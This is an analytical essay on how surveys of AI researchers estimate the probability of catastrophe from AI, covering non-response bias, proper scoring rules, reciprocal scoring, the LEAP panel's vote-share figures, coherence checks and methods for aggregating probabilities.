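For the 2023 wave of ESPAI, the organisers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR), and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Such a list includes doctoral students with one co-authored paper but leaves out senior engineers at companies that keep their research secret. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list also omits the main conferences on AI ethics. The 2022 wave had used only NeurIPS and ICML, and researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions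 to those from the original two. But the added venues are all technical, so this is weak evidence of how ethicists would have answered.

The University College London team used a much broader frame of authors who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on the repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI.

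| Survey | Frame | Invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Authors at leading machine-learning conferences | About 9,400 | 582 | 6% |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

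These rates depend on what the organisers count. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent because they include all 7,595 people who started the survey, whereas the 4 per cent counts only the answers they analysed. ESPAI's 15 per cent excludes 1,607 email addresses that did not work, and including them would lower it to 14 per cent. ESPAI's response rate was at least twice the London survey's under any definition applied to both.

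A high response rate helps little if the list covers the wrong people. Bensinger's survey had a response rate of 38 per cent, but everyone he invited worked on long-term AI risk. When respondents select themselves, there may be no list. For example, nobody knows how people who did not attend the lecture that Kestin and Soares studied would have answered.

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Pew could not correct the sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, as pollsters usually do, because no reliable figures describe the whole population of AI experts. It therefore presents the results as the views of those who responded.

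### When missing answers cause bias

A low response rate alone doesn't make a result wrong. If people ignored ESPAI's invitation for reasons unrelated to their opinions, 2,778 answers would represent the full list very well. Non-response bias arises when whatever leads people to take part is related to what the survey is estimating, according to Robert Groves and colleagues (quoted in *The Presentation of a Web Survey*). Interest in the topic is an obvious candidate. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) set out to test whether interested people are more likely to respond, and whether payment weakens this tendency.

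The response rate limits how large the bias can be. On ESPAI's general question, 47 per cent of respondents gave extinction or comparable disempowerment a probability of at least 10 per cent. With a 15 per cent response rate, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if none of the non-respondents held that view, to 92 per cent, if all of them did. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the results noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the range would be 28 to 68 per cent. ESPAI therefore needs other evidence that its respondents resemble the people who did not reply.

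### ESPAI's defences

The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from influencing whether they responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers. In 2022 they tried different combinations of logos, some including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each combination had a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent before reminders. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.

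They also paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, they offered the money to 5 per cent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 per cent. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. A larger payment may not raise the rate further. Katja Grace wrote, in reply to critics of the announcement, that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

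About 95 per cent of people who began answering the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least worried 5 per cent had dropped out and another 5 per cent had skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5 per cent. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 per cent finished.

In 2023, 492 people opened the AI Impacts survey but answered nothing. AI Impacts notes that they could see only three pages, and that only the third mentioned extinction. Still, they made up 15 per cent of everyone who opened the survey. Of those who did answer, 58 per cent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. If all 492 had answered and given a lower probability, that share would have been 49 per cent.

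The organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited.

These imbalances seem to have had little effect on the headline result. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. The share giving at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes was 59 per cent among the highly cited and 58 per cent overall, though it was only 48 per cent among people with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10 per cent, so correcting for the lower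 response rate would raise the estimate. But public records don't contain opinions, so the comparison cannot show whether, among professors of the same age, sex and citation count, the more worried ones were more likely to reply.

### The people who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read ESPAI's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see money spent on careful analysis of each risk.

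Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey had mentioned extinction. ESPAI's general question does not assume HLMI, and its median was also 5 per cent, so the assumption cannot have produced that figure.

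Grace's reply justifies asking the question but doesn't address how Dietterich's absence affects the results. If researchers who think the risk is negligible also tend to object to the questions and refuse to answer, the results will overstate the field's concern. A vague invitation cannot prevent this, because people can still quit once they open the survey and see the questions.

Whether researchers respond doesn't depend only on what they think of the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Mitchell ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that this leaves surveys with more junior respondents, which is consistent with the lower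 response from highly cited researchers.

Nobody has good evidence of how common refusals like Dietterich's are. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they had declined partly because they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. AI Impacts says that, judging by this tiny poll, something like 10 per cent of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions, but considers that unlikely. Even if the figure were right and all of those people would have answered below 10 per cent, the 47 per cent would fall only to 43, provided the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

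An earlier survey met the same objection. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that a conference speaker would not consider answering "such a biased questionnaire". They picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond, but only three did. All three expected HLMI sooner than the average for their group, the opposite of what the organisers had feared, though three people are far too few to settle the matter.

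### How strong the selection would have to be

A short calculation shows how much bias it would take to overturn a result. Let *p* be the share of everyone invited who would give at least some chosen probability, and let *s* be the share among those who responded. If people who would give at least that much are *k* times as likely to respond as the rest, then

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Solving this for the true share gives

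*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

The table applies the formula to two of ESPAI's results from 2023.

| *k* | At least 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes | At least 10% for extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people less likely to respond) | 67% | 57% |
| 1 (no selection) | 58% | 47% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 41% | 31% |
| 3 | 32% | 23% |

A *k* of 1.4 would bring the 58 per cent down to half, and any higher value would push the median for "extremely bad" outcomes below 5 per cent. With an overall response rate of 15 per cent, a *k* of 1.4 means that about 17.5 per cent of the more worried group replied and 12.5 per cent of the others, which is not a large difference. A *k* of 3 would need response rates of about 28 and 9 per cent.

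One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and pointed out that the largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. The 1.5-fold figure is a sensible guide to what is likely, but the difference could be larger, because opinions about AI may have more effect than age or employer on whether someone answers an AI survey.

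If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others (*k* = 1.5), 48 per cent of all researchers would put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more, and 37 per cent would put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. So it is uncertain whether the median researcher's answer would be 5 per cent or a little less. Differences in response rates are much harder to accept as an explanation for the finding that a large minority see a considerable risk. Worried researchers would have to be about 17 times as likely to respond as the others for the true share giving at least 10 per cent to be as low as 5 in 100.

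### What the answers of uninterested people rule out

Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. This is AI Impacts' best reply to the charge of bias, because it rules out the explanation that a group of people devoted to AI safety produced the headline figure.

Removing the enthusiasts doesn't rule out selection among people with little interest. Suppose that 1,000 such people are invited and 400 of them would give at least 5 per cent. If 24 per cent of those 400 reply and 15 per cent of the other 600 do, the organisers get 96 answers of at least 5 per cent and 90 lower ones. The median is then at least 5 per cent, although most of the 1,000 would have given less. Removing the enthusiasts also doesn't bring back people like Dietterich, who know the subject well and reject the questions.

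Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a somewhat higher median, 9 per cent. One table in Grace and colleagues' paper shows 71 per cent of this group putting the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, but another gives the group's median for those outcomes as 5 per cent. These figures cannot both be right, so the 71 per cent is not safe to quote.

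### Familiarity and concern

Field looked more directly at whether people who know about AI safety are more worried. Most of the 111 respondents were academics, while 16 per cent were from industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 professional contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship programme in Cambridge.

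Participants rated how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it.

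People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a survey of typical AI researchers understates the probability of catastrophe they would give if they were better informed. Alternatively, people may read about AI and learn the vocabulary because they already fear it. In that case, a sample chosen for its knowledge of AI safety would consist largely of people who were worried before they acquired that knowledge.

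The way respondents were recruited may also have produced part of the correlation. Safety researchers knew the terms better than the other respondents and were much less inclined to call the risks overstated, so adding even ten of them to a sample of about a hundred would strengthen the correlation. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation among the academics alone.

Two pieces of evidence count against the first interpretation, at least in its simple form. Field randomly gave participants one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This was a weak test, because only 87 people continued past the reading and a short passage is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimates.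 But most of them were forecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently to the same arguments.

Designers should record how familiar respondents are with AI safety but not treat the most familiar as the best judges of the risk. A better test of how familiarity affects estimates would offer a randomly chosen group of AI researchers a paid course covering the arguments on both sides, and ask both those offered the course and those not offered it for a probability before the course and some months after.

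### Following up the people who do not reply

Organisers can address non-response bias better by following up a random sample of non-respondents than by sending more invitations, because a larger sample with the same pattern of refusals has the same bias. They could telephone 200 randomly chosen non-respondents, offer a larger payment and ask only the question about catastrophe.

Suppose half of the 200 answer, and 30 per cent of those give a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the main survey. With a 15 per cent response to the original invitation, the corrected share is

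0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 30% = 32.6%

This estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and it assumes the 100 people who answered the follow-up resemble the 100 who still refused. That assumption may be wrong, but it is considerably weaker than assuming the first 15 per cent represent everyone. Müller and Bostrom got replies from three of 28 people, which shows that the method can fail if organisers rely on email alone.

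A cheaper experiment can measure how much a survey's stated topic affects who takes part. Organisers can tell a random half of the invitation list that the survey is about progress in AI and the other half that it is about risks from AI, then ask both halves the same questions, starting with the probability of catastrophe. If the group told about risks gives higher answers, the description probably attracted people who were more worried, although it may also have influenced how they answered. Similar answers would make it less likely that views on risk affected who took part.

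## Rewarding and checking forecasts that cannot yet be verified

ESPAI paid respondents $50 whatever they answered, which encouraged them to finish the survey but not to think hard about each question. Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, which requires an outcome to compare with each forecast. A survey on human extinction has no usable outcome, so its designer needs another way to reward careful answers or to check them.

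### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if people can expect the lowest penalty by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 20 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.64 (0.8²) if it rains and 0.04 (0.2²) if it stays dry.

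If a person believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the penalty they should expect is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The reported probability, *r*, affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals the person's actual belief, *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 5 per cent can therefore expect a penalty of 0.0475 for answering honestly, 0.0500 for answering zero and 0.0700 for answering 20 per cent.

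A quadratic scoring rule fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Respondents could only ever receive the penalty for survival, *r*², where *r* is the probability of extinction they report, so their best answer is zero whatever they believe. With a deadline of 2100, most respondents would not live to collect anyway.

Survival would also be very weak evidence about who had forecast better. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, which implies survival probabilities of 97 and 99.62 per cent. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the odds of the experts' figure being right rather than the superforecasters' would fall by less than 3 per cent. If a hundred independent risks of this size all failed to occur, that would favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1, but extinction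 from AI is a single risk.

The Brier score also does little to discourage people from misreporting small probabilities. If somebody believes 1 per cent but reports one in a million, their expected penalty rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, point to logarithmic scoring, which severely penalises people for nearly ruling out something that then happens. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever occurred, so the same false report would raise the expected penalty from 0.056 to 0.138. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for rare events that a forecaster can see resolved, but neither rule can be applied until the outcome is known.

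### Paying people to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) judges forecasters against other people's forecasts because the outcome is not yet known. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organisers can score these forecasts of other people's answers, called metapredictions, as soon as both groups have answered.

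The scheme is meant to draw out people's own beliefs indirectly. If you think the other group is careful and unbiased, your best guess at its answer is your best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can write 0 without any work, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million by serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could settle on any of the three figures. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, they have to do the modelling too to match her answer.

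The second of those assumptions fails for AI catastrophe, since the XPT's specialists and superforecasters worked on the question for months and stayed far apart. A model in the same paper shows what happens then. A forecaster who cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π* does best to report

*f* = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

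In the model, each person has one piece of unbiased information and no reason to expect the others to differ, so their estimate of the truth matches their estimate of the group's median and they report it honestly. But a researcher might believe the risk is 20 per cent, expect a median of 1 per cent from a group of superforecasters, and care four times as much about the prize as about the truth. The researcher's best report is then (20 + 4 × 1)/5, or 4.8 per cent. The payment rewards conformity, and a reader who took 4.8 per cent for the researcher's belief would greatly underestimate it.

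Private information causes the same trouble. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, and calculate that if each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for confidential test results inside an AI company, which an employee can safely assume the other team will never see. To guard against laziness and collusion, they also recommend making contributions to team discussions visible, keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

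### Two tests of the method

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of winning a $100 prize. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the average of the group whose prizes depended on luck. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

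| Basis of the prize | People | Error of central forecast | Error over the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Both accuracy prizes clearly beat the lottery. The prize for predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as the prize for predicting the outcome when judged on the central forecast, but slightly worse when judged on the whole range. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the latter about 3 times in 100.

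This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder and forecast better on ordinary short-run questions. But the superforecasters on the reference panel were competing to be close to the outcome, so the participants were predicting the forecasts of people who had an incentive to be accurate. On questions about extinction, neither group would ever be scored against an outcome.

The second test came closer to that situation. In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would change the number of deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could check these estimates directly, but the two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and their combined median was far too low. It was 280,000 for 2020, against an official count of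 just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, against nearly 317,000 by the end of September 2021. The 2020 toll was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so they had not ruled it out. Their agreement on policies may still have been well founded, but the same forecasters had collectively underestimated the number of deaths. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

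In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accordingly call such measures a silver standard and observed outcomes the gold standard. They would trust a silver measure only where it has reduced noise or bias or has predicted something observable. They also suggest pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, which asks respondents to predict others' forecasts. This pairing is essential for a survey on catastrophe. The survey should ask first for the respondent's own probability and use it as the headline result, then ask for the paid prediction of others' forecasts and label it as such.

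### A vote share reported as a probability

Asking only the second kind of question caused a problem for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. The survey asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answers were 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. The institute's announcement presented these percentages as probabilities, as if experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

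*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post from November 2025, argues that a forecast of the share of panellists who will choose a scenario is not a probability. One person might be 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of panellists would choose the slow scenario, and another 99 per cent sure, but both should answer 30 when asked for the share. Likewise, a candidate forecast to get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55 per cent chance of winning.

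The objection is easiest to see in numbers. If the prize depends on squared distance, as in Karger and colleagues' scheme, a panellist does best to report the average share they expect:

*expected share* = *P*(rapid) × *share if rapid* + *P*(not rapid) × *share if not rapid*

Here are three invented panellists who would all correctly answer 30 per cent.

| Panellist | Own probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
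|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Only for panellist A, who expects the panel to be unanimous and right, is the vote share also a probability.

The institute's reading would have worked for the critic's other analogy, in which people are asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will agree that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Volcanologists can be expected to agree about an eruption, so the share should be nearly 0 or nearly 100 per cent. Under a squared-distance rule, someone who thinks an eruption 51 per cent likely should answer 51, not 100 as the critic concluded. LEAP's panellists can't be expected to agree like this about AI. One of the LEAP report's authors mentioned in reply that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while the critic thought it very ambitious for 2030.

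That author, who was not speaking officially for the institute, defended the presentation as "intersubjective resolution", in which the panel's later judgment stands in for the fact. The question has no objective answer, and a metaprediction at least lets the organisers reward accuracy. This is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answer as the probability of the scenario. By 2 December 2025 the institute had accepted the point and changed its report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to find that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

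The correction makes the sentence true, but readers still can't tell what the panellists believed. Some may have misread the question, as the institute's staff did when they wrote up the results, and given their own probability. Separately asking panellists how likely they thought each scenario was and how likely each was to get the most votes would have prevented the problem. Both questions ask for probabilities, and the organisers could score answers to the second in 2030.

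The same critic had first complained that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic wanted an option in which AI more or less stagnates, and feared that without one, respondents would anchor on fast progress. The report's author replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that other LEAP questions deal with the extremes.

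The reply establishes that someone who expects stagnation can choose "slow" without contradiction. It doesn't show whether the list of scenarios changed what people expected. Testing that would require giving a random half of the panel a second version that includes a stagnation scenario. The critic's premise has weakened, at least for software, where the best models were already completing three-hour tasks reliably by May 2026.

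### What short-run accuracy shows

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 items were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with the forecasts from 2022. The 38 items included four benchmarks of AI progress. Three were AI's scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was the date of AI's first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025.

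| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Both did poorly on the Olympiad question, where a forecast of 8.6 per cent gets a Brier penalty of 0.84 and one of 2.3 per cent gets 0.95. A forecast of 50 per cent would have got 0.25.

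The results on climate technology count against placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Perhaps specialists expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why experts did better on AI but worse on climate. Over all 38 items, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

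The four benchmark results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same advance in language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who missed it was likely to be wrong four times. More recent forecasts show the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's median expert predicted a top score of 14 per cent in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems. It judges from results published after the survey closed that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

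An error about the pace of AI progress bears on only part of a forecast of catastrophe. In the follow-up to the XPT, worried specialists and sceptics disagreed about what powerful AI would do, not about whether it would arrive. A sceptic who learns that AI is ten years ahead of schedule should expect powerful AI sooner, and perhaps less time for safety work, but has no direct reason to think such AI would kill everyone. This may be why short-run accuracy in the XPT had no correlation with views on existential risk. Some items that resolve in 2030 come closer to the dispute. One, which still concerns AI's arrival rather than its consequences, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

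Short-run questions are therefore worth including because they can identify respondents who follow the field poorly and show that a whole panel's timelines are too slow. Surveys should not use the answers to weight respondents' probabilities of extinction until someone finds a link between the two.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has attacked this use of forecasting records. In a 2022 paper, he and two co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock, who leads that research, wrote a reply with two colleagues, and *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) responds to it.

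Their argument is about the difference between how likely a loss is to pass some threshold and how large the loss will be if it does. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a loss exceeds *x*. The expected loss from events beyond a threshold *K* is then

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ₖ^∞ *P*(*x*) d*x*

A yes-or-no forecast gives only *P*(*K*), which determines only the first term. The second term depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Suppose the probability falls as a power of the loss, so that *P*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*^*α*. For *α* above 1, the expected loss is the first term multiplied by *α*/(*α* − 1). This multiplier is 1.5 when *α* is 3 and 11 when *α* is 1.1. When *α* is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put *α* for pandemics and wars well below 1, and conclude that skill at forecasting *P*(*K*) provides no information about the expected loss.

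The mathematics is right, but how much the objection matters depends on which catastrophe a survey asks about. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so the worst case is at most ten times the XPT's threshold of a tenth of humanity. If only living people count, no death toll is higher than extinction's. The objection matters more for a question with a low threshold, such as a million deaths. A designer can address it by asking for the probability of several death tolls, for example 1, 10 and 50 per cent of humanity and extinction, which gives a rough picture of the tail.

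Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never aimed to measure tails. The tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies used questions about outcomes that experts considered 10 to 90 per cent likely, because those reveal differences in skill. They also argued that even precaution requires probabilities, since without them anyone who can invent a frightening story could stop any technology, from modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They gave the example of a president in 2019, who ought to act differently if the estimated probability of a pandemic in the next year rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Taleb and colleagues asked in return whether refining the chance of a clash in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would make any practical difference.

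Both examples are persuasive, because one probability rises tenfold and the other barely moves. The estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent for extinction from AI differ eightfold, so knowing which was right would matter a great deal. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and nobody knows how quickly. That concession is the most important point for these surveys, because a record on questions with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent is weak support for anyone's judgment about a probability of 0.38 per cent.

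### Testing a person's answers against each other

Inconsistent answers reveal an error even before the outcome is known. Suppose a respondent gives extinction a probability of 6 per cent and "extinction or disempowerment" 4 per cent. These can't both be right, because the second event includes the first. The table compares the total Brier penalty for these answers with the total for answering 5 per cent to both.

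| What happens | 6% and 4% | 5% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| Disempowerment without extinction | 0.9252 | 0.9050 |
| Extinction | 1.8052 | 1.8050 |

The second pair does better in every possible future. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them gets a lower Brier penalty whatever happens. The designer can therefore tell, before the outcome is known, that the respondent's answers are worse than they need to be.

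The three-question version of the survey, which separates the arrival of HLMI from its consequences, allows a similar test. A person might give HLMI a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 10 per cent chance if it arrives and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall chance of catastrophe of 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 1%, or 7.3 per cent. If the same person had earlier put the overall chance at 3 per cent, at least one of the four numbers isn't what they believe.

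Logically impossible answers are common enough to be worth counting. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey because they gave such answers to at least two of the ten questions, for example by giving a higher value for the 25th percentile than for the 50th. Excluding these people can bias a survey of opinion, because their views may differ from those of other respondents. It is better to show respondents their inconsistent answers, let them revise, keep both the original and revised answers, and publish the main result with and without those who remain inconsistent.

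The related questions should also be spaced apart in the survey. People who see them together can use arithmetic to make their answers fit, and then the test measures only whether they noticed the connection. Passing proves little, because someone who answers zero, or 90 per cent, to every question is also coherent.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they could easily have disagreed. In November 2026, Kauk gave ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

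Similar figures from these models are less impressive than similar figures from 241 people who had investigated separately, because developers train the models on much of the same text, including the published surveys and years of argument about them. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Answers also varied less among models released after early March 2026 than among older ones. This could be because newer models understand the risk better, or only because their training data overlap more.

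A standard formula shows how quickly shared material uses up the value of a large sample. If every pair of *n* sources has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. For 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. A thousand more models would leave it at about 2, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

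AI researchers share less material than language models do, as their much wider spread of answers suggests, but the formula applies to them too. Many have read the same few estimates, and a second survey of the same community will repeat any errors in those estimates. Kauk proposes testing whether models still answer about 10 per cent when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Survey designers cannot remove what researchers have already read, but after respondents give their own estimates, they can ask which published ones each person remembers seeing and compare the answers of those who remember none with the rest.

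## Combining, reporting and comparing results

Survey organisers have to reduce hundreds of probabilities to one or two figures that people can quote. On ESPAI's general question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so the choice between them changed the result about threefold.

Writers have quoted both medians and means. Scientific American reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers from AI, gives "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". That is the mean answer to the version of the question with a deadline, for which the median was also 5 per cent. The quotation leaves out disempowerment but is otherwise accurate. The mean makes the researchers sound nearly three times as worried as the median does.

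### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five researchers answer 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 60 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 76.1, divided by five, or 15.2 per cent.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). It then multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of people:

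*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The combined probability is *O*/(1 + *O*), where *O* is the geometric mean of the odds. Here the five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1.5, so *O* is 0.039 and the combined probability is 3.7 per cent. Changing one answer at a time shows how much each answer affects the result under each method.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
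|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 60% | 5% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 5% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

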